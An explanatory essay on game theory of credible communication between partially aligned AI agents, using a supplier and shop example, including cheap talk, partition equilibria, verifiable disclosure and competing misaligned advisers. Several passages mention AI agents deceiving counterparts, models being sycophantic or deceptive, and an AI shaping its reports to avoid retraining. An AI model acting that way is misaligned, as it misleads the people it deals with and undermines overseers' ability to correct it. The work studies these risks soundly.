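# When partially aligned AI agents can credibly communicate with each other

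## What it takes for one agent to believe another

Credible communication is a subject in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It concerns when one party has good reason to believe what another tells it. Two parties who want the same thing can simply talk, and two who want opposite things have nothing useful to tell each other. Most dealings are between parties who are partially aligned, meaning that their goals overlap but do not coincide. Thomas Schelling remarked on the contrast between shared and opposite goals in 1960, and according to *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), the intermediate cases prompted Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to write their classic model of 1982. When to believe another party has lately become a practical question for AI agents, programs built on language models that buy, sell and negotiate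 for a person or a firm.

Suppose a supplier and a shop each have an AI agent acting for them. The supplier's agent sees sales across the whole region and can tell how many crates the shop will need next week. The shop's agent places the order but doesn't have this information. Both firms do badly if the shop runs out of stock or if stock rots. But the supplier earns a margin on every crate, so it would like the shop to order somewhat more than it needs.

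The supplier's agent is the sender, the agent that knows something and sends a message. The shop's agent is the receiver, which reads the message and acts. The distance between their two ideal orders is the sender's bias, b. Let the need, θ, be anything from 0 to 100 crates, and let b be 5 crates. If the shop orders a crates, a standard way to write the payoffs is

shop: −(θ − a)²  supplier: −(θ + b − a)²

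so each side loses more the further the order lands from its own ideal. (On a scale where the largest possible need counts as 1, this b is 0.05.) To say that an agent wants or prefers something means only that it acts so as to raise its number.

Now the supplier's agent sends a message: "you will need 80 crates". The message doesn't bind either firm or directly affect its payoff, and the shop's agent can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. It can still affect payoffs indirectly, because the shop's order depends on what the supplier's agent says. A misled shop orders the wrong amount, which also hurts the supplier if the two firms' interests are close enough. Some economists have concluded that nobody should pay attention to cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) attributes to confusing "no direct effect" with "no effect".

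### One contract clause

A smaller version of the example shows how much credibility depends on the payoffs. Suppose the need is equally likely to be 40 or 80 crates, and the shop can order only one of those amounts. Under the contract, the supplier takes back unsold crates at its own expense. Each cell below lists the supplier's payoff first and the shop's second. The numbers come from Farrell and Rabin's example of a firm hiring a worker.

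| | Shop orders 80 | Shop orders 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Need is 80 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Need is 40 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Without a message, the shop's agent would average 0.5 by ordering 80 and 1.5 by ordering 40, so it orders 40. The supplier then averages 0.5.

Suppose the supplier's agent reports the need truthfully and the shop's agent orders whatever the report names. The supplier's agent would lose by lying. If the need is 80 and it claims 40, it gets 0 instead of 2. If the need is 40 and it claims 80, the crates come back and it gets 0 instead of 1. The shop's agent therefore has no reason to doubt the report. The average payoffs rise to 1.5 for the supplier and 2 for the shop. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by departing from it alone. In a game of this sort, equilibrium also requires that the receiver's beliefs after each message the sender actually uses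 follow, by Bayes' rule, from how the sender uses that message.

Then the firms sign a new contract without the returns clause. An order of 80 now brings the supplier 2 whatever the need, so the bottom left cell of the table becomes 2, 0 and the other cells stay the same. When the need is 40, the supplier's agent now does better by claiming 80. The shop's agent can work this out. It would hear "80" in either case, so it learns nothing from the claim and goes back to ordering 40 every week. The supplier's average falls back to 0.5 and the shop's to 1.5, so the supplier, which gained the freedom to lie, loses more than the shop. Even in weeks when the need really is 80, the supplier's agent can't change the order by telling the truth.

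The goals did not have to match perfectly for the first contract to work. If the supplier had earned 0.5 or 0.9 from an unneeded large order, its agent would still have preferred to report a need of 40 honestly, but above 1 it would have preferred to lie. Honesty also tolerates some bias when we measure the bias in crates. With a bias of 5 and a need of 40, the supplier's ideal order is 45. An honest report brings an order of 40, which is 5 too few, while the only available lie brings 80, which is 35 too many. The agent prefers honesty here until the bias passes 20 crates, half the gap between the two possible needs. Wolitzky points out that in cases of this kind, such robustness depends on there being only a few possible states. If the need can be 40, 41 or 42, the agent can exaggerate slightly, and with a bias of 5 it will no longer always report the exact need.

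### Why ignoring everything is always possible

Both contracts have an equilibrium in which messages convey nothing. If the shop's agent ignores every message and always orders 40, the supplier's agent loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to the need, and the shop's agent is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game of cheap talk has one because the argument doesn't depend on the game's payoffs. When the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as babbling.

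A proof that honest talk is an equilibrium does not establish that agents will talk honestly. Under the first contract, Farrell and Rabin would call babbling absurd. The two sides share a language, so the listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want them to believe it. The listener should doubt the message only if the answer gives them a reason to. This argument is about how people interpret language and does not follow from the mathematics. It applies to AI agents to the extent that they interpret messages in the same way, and language models do at least share the language.

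People sometimes believe more than the payoffs seem to warrant. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarizes a 2011 experiment by Özer and colleagues that nearly matches the shop example with the roles reversed. A manufacturer has a private forecast of demand, and a supplier must decide how much capacity to build. In the laboratory, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher messages, and suppliers who received higher messages built more. The standard prediction is that the message will be unrelated to the forecast and the supplier will ignore it. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, but they still model a speaker who tells the truth only when it benefits from doing so. Whether that assumption suits an AI agent is an open question.

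### Reports and promises

The need for crates is a fact that the supplier's agent cannot change. Agents also announce what they are going to do, and these announcements have to pass an extra test to be believed.

When a sender reports a fact, the receiver can ask whether the sender would want the report believed if it were true but not if it were false. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this test self-signalling. When the sender announces an intention, the receiver can also ask whether the sender would want to carry it out if the receiver believed it. If so, the message is self-committing.

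"Our lorry will come on Tuesday" passes all three. The shop needs staff on hand to unload, so a lorry that arrives on the wrong day wastes everybody's time. The supplier wants the shop to expect Tuesday only if the lorry is coming on Tuesday, and once the shop has called in staff for that day, the supplier has every reason to send the lorry then.

An announcement can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Suppose the firms are considering a joint promotion. If both put money into it, each gets 9, and if neither does, each gets 7. If only one joins, it gets 0, and the other gets 8 because it gains customers without paying. The supplier's agent announces that it will join. This is self-committing because, if the shop's agent believes it and joins too, the supplier does better by keeping its word (9) than by breaking it (8). But it is not self-signalling, because a supplier that secretly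 plans to stay out also wants the shop to join, which would raise its own payoff from 7 to 8, so its agent would make the same announcement. Joining is worth the risk for the shop only if its agent is at least seven-eighths sure that the supplier will join.

Robert Aumann devised this game in 1990. It is usually described as two hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits separately. Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but still suspected that talk would help.

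*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this disagreement with 252 people in Barcelona. In each round, one member of a pair marked their intended move on a slip of paper, and the other read it before choosing. Partners changed every round and stayed anonymous, so nobody had a reputation to protect. Both players chose the cooperative move in 16% of pairings without messages and 86% with them. Senders who announced the cooperative move made that move 94% of the time. One of the three sets of payoffs was the promotion game's above, multiplied by ten, and it gave much the same result as the others.

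Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In this game, announcing cooperation is neither self-signalling nor self-committing. Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of those who promised actually cooperated. A general respect for written promises therefore cannot explain the high figure in the other game.

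A third variant is awkward for both camps. Charness had senders choose their move before writing the message. The payoffs were the same as before, but announcements of cooperation were now true only 57% of the time. Results also varied widely between groups. When a sender announced cooperation, the cooperative move made up 7% of all moves by senders and receivers in one group and 100% in another. The definitions suggest why the order might matter. Once the sender has moved, a stated "intention" is really a report of fact. Being believed can no longer give the sender a reason to keep the promise, so the only remaining question is whether the message is self-signalling. It could therefore be worth an agent noticing whether a message says "we have reserved 40 crates for you" or "we will reserve 40 crates for you".

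### Lies and honest errors

A lie is a message that the sender believes is false and sends to a receiver that may rely on it, while an honest error is a false message that agrees with the information the sender had. If the supplier's agent tells the shop it will need 80 units and the shop needs only 40, the agent lied if its own forecast was 40 but made an honest error if its forecast was 80. Broken promises divide in the same way, since a lorry can miss a Tuesday delivery because the supplier found a better customer or because the engine failed. Both kinds of failure are deviations, meaning false messages or broken promises where the receiver expected honesty, and they look the same to the shop.

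A single wrong report is stronger evidence of lying when honest errors are rarer. Suppose that one in ten suppliers' agents always reports 80, while the other nine pass on a forecast that is right nine times in ten. An agent that always reports 80 will do so before a need of 40 in half of all weeks, and an honest agent will do so in one week out of twenty. Weighting these rates by the share of each kind of agent gives 0.050 and 0.045, so one such week raises the probability that the shop is dealing with a habitual liar from 10% to about 53%. If forecasts were right 99 times in 100, the same event would raise it to about 92%.

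AI agents can be honestly wrong in ways that human traders mostly aren't. They confabulate, which means they produce false statements with no intent to mislead. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists this among the traits that set agents apart from people. Agents can also misunderstand what their owners want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after chatting with each person for about five minutes. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Such an agent could sincerely but wrongly tell a trading partner that its owner would love a certain novel.

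### Agents with different owners

AI agents increasingly work for different owners; if they all worked for one, believing each other would mostly be a matter of communicating clearly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) notes that Walmart uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyer and seller in a week-long market for employees' belongings. How owners should expect such agents to behave is still unsettled, so Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the other side, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026).

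Liang and Xu also ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew the state of demand and the seller did not. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Removing ordinary language and allowing only numerical offers changed how they divided the gains. With OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The use of language therefore affected the split, but this result doesn't show whether the messages carried true information about demand.

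*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that aligning each agent with its own owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. The supplier's agent in the example is biased because it serves the supplier faithfully. The paper's account of information asymmetry, where one party to a joint decision knows more than the other, starts with the used-car market. The buyer cannot take the seller's word that a car is sound, so a sale that would have suited both falls through, as with the second contract. Hammond and colleagues expect that as AI improves, limits on how much agents can transmit will matter less and the incentive to keep information private will matter more. They add that general progress in AI may not fix these bargaining failures, because the cause is strategic rather than a lack of ability. Agents may also have reason to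 deceive agents that act for other people.

Hammond and colleagues are more pessimistic about trust. Agents may earn little of it by default, from people or from each other, because owners can run them remotely and create or delete them easily, and because agents can persuade and conceal. One remedy is commitment, which means an agent binds itself so that it can't break its word or would lose by doing so. For instance, an AI agent might bind itself to erase whatever the other side tells it in confidence, which no human negotiator can reliably do. But commitment can make threats believable as well as promises. Hammond and colleagues are more hopeful about unique identifiers, which would link each agent to a record of its past conduct.

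The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists the question among its research priorities. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats the sycophantic and deceptive behaviour of current models as arguable evidence that they already act strategically, and asks what information models will choose to reveal as they become more strategic. It also asks which disclosure strategies are best for the AI, how varied and stable the equilibria are, and whether designers can build mechanisms that draw out more information, for example by restricting the form of messages. AISI mostly has in mind a human overseer or a supervising model as the receiver, whereas the receiver in the example here is a trading partner, but the structure is the same. The agenda also raises a problem with little precedent in economics, because economists usually take the sender's goals as given. A developer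 can respond to an AI's reports by changing its goals through further training, and an AI that knows this may shape its reports to avoid the change.

Researchers hold four views on what makes an agent's message believable. The first is that shared interests limit how much an agent can credibly communicate, so a supplier's agent whose interests differ more from the shop's can credibly give only a wider range for how much the shop needs. The second is that the receiver doesn't need to trust the sender when it can check the evidence, because the shop has reason to be suspicious if the supplier's agent could show its sales records but withholds them. The third is that future dealings keep agents honest, since a lie that sells a few extra crates this week can lead the shop to disbelieve the supplier for many weeks afterwards. The fourth is that agents trained to be honest reveal more than we would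 expect from their interests, which would mean that the shop should consider how the supplier's agent was made as well as what it stands to gain.

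## First view: shared interests set the limit on what talk can carry

When there were only two possible needs, the supplier's agent either told the truth or lied. When the need can be any number of crates, the agent can also be truthful but vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased sender can credibly name a range that contains the truth, but can't credibly say where in that range it lies. The width of the ranges depends on the bias.

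In the simplest version of their model, the need θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 100 crates. The payoffs are the squared losses from the shop example, both sides know the bias b, and the supplier's agent sends one message before the shop orders. Most of the examples below use a bias of 4 crates (b = 0.04) instead of the earlier 5 because it gives rounder numbers.

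### Why exact reports fail

Suppose the shop's agent believes every report. When the need is 50, the supplier's ideal order is 54, so its agent reports 54 and gets that order. The shop's agent notices that its orders are 4 crates too high and starts subtracting 4, so the supplier's agent starts reporting 58. Each correction leads to a bigger exaggeration, and since a claim above 100 would be absurd, more and more of the high needs get reported as the same few numbers near 100.

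A cleverer code would not help, because if the shop's agent could work out the exact need from the message, the supplier's agent would send the message for a need 4 crates higher. So with any bias above zero, no equilibrium lets the shop's agent learn the exact need every time.

Vague reports can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. If the supplier's agent can only say "low" or "high", it can't ask for 4 extra crates. It can only ask for dozens extra, which is more than it wants when the need is well below the cutoff for "high".

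### How wide the ranges must be

Suppose cut-offs θ₀ = 0 < θ₁ < … < θ_N = 1 divide the scale into N intervals, and the message gives only the interval that contains the need. Every need within an interval is equally likely, so the shop's agent does best by ordering the midpoint.

Now take a need exactly at the cut-off θₙ. If the supplier's agent strictly preferred the higher of the two neighbouring orders, it would still prefer it just below the cut-off and would exaggerate there. If it strictly preferred the lower order, it would understate needs just above the cut-off. It must therefore be indifferent. Its loss depends only on distance, so its ideal order, θₙ + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

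θₙ + b = ½ [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the supplier's agent can be fairly precise about low needs but only vague about high ones. This makes sense because the agent always wants a bigger order, so it has the least reason to fake a claim of low need.

If the shortest interval has length ℓ, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on. They add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1, so

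ℓ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

Each interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest such N is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

With b = 0.04, four intervals are possible because 2 × 0.04 × 12 = 0.96. Five are not, since 2 × 0.04 × 20 = 1.6. The shortest interval is 0.04/4 = 0.01, and the others are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. In crates:

| The need lies between | Length of the interval | The shop orders |
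|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 18 | 17 | 9.5 |
| 18 and 51 | 33 | 34.5 |
| 51 and 100 | 49 | 75.5 |

When the need is 50 crates, the supplier would like an order of 54. An honest message leads to an order of 34.5, which is 19.5 too few, and an exaggerated one leads to 75.5, which is 21.5 too many, so the supplier's agent stays honest. When the need is 51, both errors are 20.5, so the two messages are equally good for the supplier. Although the firms disagree by only 4 crates, in about half of all weeks the supplier's agent can credibly say nothing more precise than "more than 51".

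Game theorists call this a partition equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model takes this form, for a much wider class of payoffs than squared losses. Wolitzky gives a short argument that the number of intervals is limited. For any two orders that the shop's agent sometimes places, there is a level of need at which the supplier's agent is indifferent between them and both firms' ideal orders lie between the two. Those ideals are b apart, so the two orders must be at least b apart, and only a limited number of orders fit on the scale. The original proof that these equilibria exist contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a correct one.

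*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the theorem to agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. If two such agents' rewards partly conflict, the size of the conflict limits how precise their messages can be in equilibrium, even if engineers give them a channel that could carry any message.

### How much uncertainty talk removes

Before any message, the shop's expected loss is the variance of the need, 1/12. After a message naming an interval of length L, the variance that remains is L²/12, and a message of that kind comes with probability L. The average loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over the intervals, which works out as

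1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

At b = 0.1 this gives 37/1200, the same figure as in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007). The percentages in the next table come from putting each bias and its largest N into the formula and comparing the result with 1/12. They were calculated for this example and are not published findings.

| Bias b | In crates | Most intervals | Widest interval, in crates | Share of variance removed |
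|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7 | 26 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 4 | 49 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 | 53 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 8 | 3 | 65 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 12 | 2 | 74 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 2 | 90 | 27% |
| 0.25 and above | 25 and above | 1 | 100 | none |

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) get the same 7, 4, 3 and 2 intervals for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. They use these as a benchmark for language models and find that the models reveal a good deal more than the benchmark. They also cite work by Condorelli and colleagues in which senders trained by reinforcement learning became less informative as their bias grew, as the theory predicts.

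The percentages look large because variance squares each error, and even a rough message rules out the largest errors. Measured in crates, talk at a bias of 4 cuts the shop's typical error from about 29 to about 11.5. That is a big improvement, but the remaining error is still nearly three times the bias that causes it.

Information also runs out abruptly as b grows. With two intervals, the share removed is ¾ − 12b², which falls at an increasing rate and reaches zero at b = 0.25. At that point the supplier wants to sell only a quarter of the scale more than the shop needs, and both firms agree that a shop that needs 90 crates should get a much bigger order than one that needs 10. Yet the supplier can't tell the shop anything with a single message. The exact threshold assumes squared losses and equally likely needs, and would change under other assumptions.

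### The sender also gains from being believed

In equilibrium the shop's agent is not fooled on average, because it knows how the supplier's agent uses each message. Its average order equals the average need, whatever the supplier would like. As a result the supplier's expected loss is always the shop's expected loss plus b². For a bias of 4 crates, in squared crates:

| | Shop's loss | Supplier's loss |
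|---|---|---|
| No information | 833 | 849 |
| Four intervals | 132 | 148 |
| Exact truth every week | 0 | 16 |

The supplier gains exactly as much as the shop when its agent moves from saying nothing to naming intervals. It would gain more if it could commit its agent to reporting exactly. The agent's freedom to exaggerate costs the supplier 132 a week and doesn't raise its average sales.

These are averages over all possible needs, and a supplier's agent that already knows this week's need may prefer to send no message. If the need is 45, the agent wants an order of 49. The honest message "between 18 and 51" leads the shop to order 34.5, whereas with no message it would order 50. So an owner setting a general policy for how its agent communicates has good reason to want the agent believed, even though silence would sometimes get a better order.

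Talk also loses some of its value because the receiver, here the shop, can't promise how it will react. According to Wolitzky, the shop would do best to stop asking for reports and let the supplier's agent place the order itself, with a cap b below the top of the scale (96 crates when the bias is 4). The shop would then get about 4 crates too many in most weeks, and its average loss would be about 15 squared crates instead of 132. Even at b = 0.25, where a single message is useless, this rule would halve the shop's loss. But the shop has to stick to the rule. Once the supplier's agent asks for 54, the shop's agent knows that the need is 50 and would rather order 50. If the supplier's agent expects that, it will exaggerate again.

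### Which equilibrium the agents reach

When four intervals are possible, so are three, two and one, and one interval is babbling. The theory so far sets only an upper limit on what talk can carry, so agents could settle on fewer intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions that this example satisfies, both sides do best on average with the largest number of intervals. That makes the largest number a natural outcome, but agents don't always reach the outcome that is best for both.

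Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. If a supplier's agent that always wants a bigger order admits that the shop needs nothing, the shop should believe it, because the agent has nothing to gain from a false admission. An equilibrium is suspect if the agent would want to make that admission but can't. With three intervals and a bias of 4, the lowest message brings an order of 8.7 crates. When the need is zero, the supplier wants 4 crates, so the lowest message misses its ideal by 4.7. It would rather the shop knew the need was zero and ordered nothing, which misses by only 4. With four intervals, the lowest message brings an order of 0.5 crates, which misses by 3.5, so the agent no longer wants to make the admission. In this model, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test.

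*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same answer by modeling learning. It assumes that messages come in an agreed order, as numbers do, and that a higher message never indicates a lower need. Each side then repeatedly chooses its best response to what the other did last. Under a condition that holds in the shop example, this process ends at the most informative equilibrium wherever it begins.

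To see why, suppose the supplier's agent always claims the maximum. Its claims are then useless, so the shop always orders 50. Given the agreed order, the shop's agent would read any lower claim as coming from the lowest need and order nothing. A supplier with a need of 10 wants 14 crates, and 0 is closer to 14 than 50 is, so its agent starts to make the lower claim. The same is true for every need below 21, so the shop's agent can now learn something about the need from the claim.

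By the end of the process, the supplier's agent uses only the highest messages available. It still exaggerates, but this doesn't mislead the shop's agent, much as two firms that have dealt with each other for years might come to understand "95" as "more than 51". An outsider who compared the messages with the facts would still count many lies.

All this gives some reason to treat the table as a prediction as well as a limit. The prediction depends heavily on the agreed order of messages, though. Language models inherit one from ordinary language, which probably makes the assumption safer for them than for agents that invent their own signals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel got the same selection by combining an agreed order with a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver credulous, or with a slight cost of lying. Wolitzky remarks that nobody knows how much either ingredient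 would achieve alone.

### When the receiver doesn't know the bias

The shop's agent needs to know b to understand what "more than 51" covers. It may know what the supplier earns per crate, but it can't see what instructions the supplier gave its agent. Morgan and Stocken studied this case in 2003, and Blume and colleagues summarize the result. If the sender might be perfectly aligned with the receiver, an aligned sender can report low states exactly, but not high ones. A biased supplier's agent would also report strong demand, to push stock, so the shop's agent discounts that report even when the supplier's agent has no bias.

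### More than one sender

Suppose two suppliers both know how much the shop needs, and both want it to order more than that. The shop's agent asks each separately and orders according to the lower report. If one supplier tells the truth, the other gains nothing by reporting more, because the higher report has no effect, and it loses by reporting less. So both tell the exact truth, however biased they are.

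Battaglini's 1999 working paper analyses equilibria of this kind and finds them fragile. Suppose each supplier has a tiny chance of misreading the data. When the reports differ, the shop's agent knows that someone has made a mistake but not who, so its best order lies between the two, and each supplier gains by raising its report slightly. The suppliers could also agree beforehand to add the same amount, and neither would lose by keeping to the agreement. If their biases point in opposite directions, the shop's agent can still learn the exact truth, provided the biases together come to no more than half the scale. But it then has to respond to some disagreements by believing something extreme, and small mistakes undermine that equilibrium too.

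Agents can communicate more credibly when the decision has more than one part. Suppose the shop orders both apples and pears, and one supplier is biased only about apples and the other only about pears. The shop's agent can ask each supplier about demand for the fruit it isn't biased about, since it has no reason to lie about that fruit.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that this trick also works in far less tidy cases, however large the biases are. Suppose the first supplier wants 10 extra crates of apples, and the second wants 6 extra of apples and 8 extra of pears. The shop's agent asks the second supplier only how many crates of apples are needed. It asks the first for a weighted total of the crates needed, 0.6 times apples plus 0.8 times pears, and then uses both answers to calculate how many crates of pears are needed.

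The first supplier can now change only the pear order, and it has no bias about pears. The second can get 8 more crates of apples only by giving up 6 of pears. That would leave it 2 crates over its ideal on apples and 14 short on pears, which is further from its ideal overall than if it is honest and ends up 6 short on apples and 8 short on pears. The general method is to ask each sender only about the direction in which the other is biased. Each sender can then move the decision only at right angles to its own bias, and every such move takes the decision further from that sender's ideal.

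When the decision has two parts, this only requires that the senders' biases don't lie along the same line. The arrangement still works if there are small mistakes and, with squared losses, even if the senders secretly agree on what to say. The senders don't need to know how large each other's biases are, but the shop's agent has to know the direction of each one.

The one real weakness of Battaglini's construction is that it assumes any combination of needs is possible. If the shop can't need more than 100 crates of fruit in all, the two reports may contradict each other, and the first supplier may understate the need for pears to leave room for more apples. Wolitzky cites a 2008 result by Ambrus and Takahashi that, when the possible needs form a bounded region with a smooth edge, no equilibrium that withstands small mistakes reveals everything. In practice, several senders would probably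 convey more than one sender could, but not everything, and Wolitzky finds little research on how much more.

### One sender and more than one subject

Even a single sender can credibly communicate more when there are two things to talk about. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* studies a sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts, such as a seller that wants a sale whatever the quality of the goods. Such a seller can credibly say that one product is better than another, but not that a product is excellent.

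In Wolitzky's version of their example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The value of each good to the buyer is a random number between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. Without talk, the buyer expects either good to be worth ½ and buys with probability ½. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers, and buys with probability ⅔. Both sides are better off. The seller has no reason to name the wrong good, because praising one lowers the buyer's estimate of the other, and the chance of a sale is ⅔ whichever good the seller names.

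But the seller has no reason to name the right good either, because it is exactly indifferent between them. Wolitzky considers this a serious objection. If the seller has even a slight private reason to push one good, such as an ageing stock of pears, it will name that good regardless, and the buyer will learn nothing from the comparison. Such comparisons are therefore most believable when the sender has some small stake in the receiver choosing well, or when the receiver can be fairly sure that the sender doesn't secretly gain more from one of the options.

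Adding readers can make a report more or less credible. If the supplier wants one shop to order more than it needs and another to order less, a public report to both can be honest where two private ones could not, because an exaggeration that works on one shop backfires with the other. If the supplier is fully aligned with one shop but has very different interests from the other, it can be honest with the first shop in private, but it may be unable to make either shop believe a public report.

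### Longer conversations and noisy channels

A long conversation can achieve more than a single message even when only one side has information, as the supplier's agent does here. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves this for games with finitely many states, and *The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) gives the corresponding result for the model with a continuous scale.

Their method uses chance. Take a bias of 10 crates. With a single message, the best equilibrium has two intervals, below 30 and above 30. With a longer conversation, the agents can do this:

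1. The supplier's agent says whether the need is above or below 20. If it is below, the shop orders 10.
2. If it is above, both agents name a whole number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, add the numbers and divide by 9. Five of the nine possible remainders count as success.
3. After a success, the supplier's agent also says whether the need is above or below 40, and the shop orders 70 or 30. After a failure, the conversation ends and the shop orders 60.

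Neither agent can tilt the lottery, because as long as one picks at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other picks. Suppose a supplier has a need of 20 and wants an order of 30. If it admits to a low need, it gets an order of 10, for a squared loss of 400. If it claims a higher need, it has a 5/9 chance of getting the 30 it wants and a 4/9 chance of getting 60, for a squared loss of 900, so its expected squared loss is also 400. A supplier with any lower need prefers to admit it. The risk of getting a far too large order makes the supplier more honest at the start.

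Noise in the channel can have a similar effect. Roger Myerson gave an example in 1991 in which two players can communicate by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time, but not by a reliable messenger. Blume and colleagues worked out the effect for the model used here. Suppose the bias is still 10 crates and the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one. When the need is below 4, the supplier's agent sends a random message, which looks the same as a garbled one. When the shop's agent sees such a message, there is a one in six chance that it was garbled, so the shop orders 10 crates instead of 2. That is closer to what the supplier wants when the need is so low, so its agent is more willing to reveal it. When the need is higher, the agent can then say whether it is above or below 32.

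These surprising results bring only small gains when the bias is small. At 10 crates, both methods cut the shop's loss from 37/1200 to 36/1200, which raises the share of variance removed from 63% to 64%. Wolitzky reports that for biases below 0.125, even a trusted mediator could do no better than the conversation. The gains matter more when the bias is too large for a single message to convey anything. Longer conversations can still convey something up to a bias of about 0.35, and suitable noise can do so up to 0.5. So although AI agents can exchange messages far more easily than people can, longer conversations alone are unlikely to make up for a conflict of interest, and the agents would have to follow a carefully designed protocol to get even these gains.

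### Choosing among several misaligned AIs

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that a user can do as well with several misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI if some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, shifted by a constant if needed, is within a small error ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. Geometrically, this means the user's payoff function lies in or near the convex hull of the AIs' payoff functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

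In one of their examples, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI aims for good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. Each drug has one maker, so if all the makers are represented, averaging the AIs' goals cancels the favouritism and leaves the doctor's own goal.

In their game, each AI first commits to a rule for how it will converse. The user sees the rules, talks to all the AIs and then acts. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user's payoff is at most 2ε lower than it would be with that aligned AI.

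The proof relies on the fact that any one of the AIs could switch to the rule that the aligned AI would use. The user would then learn the best action and take it, so the outcome would be the same whichever AI switched. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so their average payoff, using the weights from the condition, wouldn't rise either. That average is within ε of the user's payoff, so the user would gain almost nothing from the switch and must already be doing almost as well as the aligned AI would allow.

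In the shop example, the condition holds exactly if one adviser wants 5 crates too many and another wants 5 too few, because the average of their payoffs is −(θ − a)² − 25, which is the shop's payoff apart from a constant. If the two want 5 and 10 too many, the condition fails because every weighted average is biased upwards by at least 5. Adding a tenth supplier that wants to sell more would not help a shop that already has nine, and the shop would do better to add an adviser that loses money when stock rots.

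Battaglini's method requires nearly the opposite condition. With two senders and two products, it works when the senders' biases point along different lines and fails when they are directly opposed. With two senders, the convex-hull condition holds exactly when their biases are directly opposed. It fails for the apple supplier and the pear supplier because averaging their biases still leaves a bias toward too much of both products.

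Collina and colleagues prove two further results under the same condition. In the first, the user reports its current beliefs honestly, without strategizing, and usually picks the action that looks best. It still does nearly as well as possible, as long as its information and the AIs' overlap in the right way. In the second, the user tries out all the AIs and then deals only with the best one. This result needs no assumption about the information, because the AIs compete to be chosen.

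The paper also tests whether the condition is realistic. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the human, and then under 100 rewordings of that prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the rewordings' judgments matched the original judgments much better than any single rewording did. Film ratings and opinion polls from real people gave similar results. This is encouraging for misalignment that comes from random errors, which cancel when averaged, but it is weaker evidence about suppliers, whose agents are all biased in the same direction for the same commercial reason.

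The result also depends on commitment, which Crawford and Sobel's sender does not have. Collina and colleagues have in mind a company that releases a model with fixed weights, so users can learn how it behaves before they rely on it. A supplier that keeps its agent's instructions private and can change them after seeing the sales figures has made no commitment that the shop's agent can observe.

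## Second view: evidence that can be checked replaces trust

So far the shop's agent has had only the supplier's word. Now suppose the supplier's agent can attach sales records that show exactly how many crates the shop will need. It can withhold the records but can't forge them. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. Two 1981 articles showed that it can lead the sender to reveal the whole truth even when the sender and receiver share no goals.

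### How silence unravels

If a supplier always wanted a bigger order, whatever the shop needed, its agent would claim the maximum every week, and the shop would learn nothing from talk alone. Suppose the shop needs 20, 40, 60 or 80 crates, all equally likely, and orders its best estimate of that need.

1. If the supplier's agent never shows its records, the shop orders the average, 50. When the need is 80, the agent does better by showing the records and getting an order of 80.
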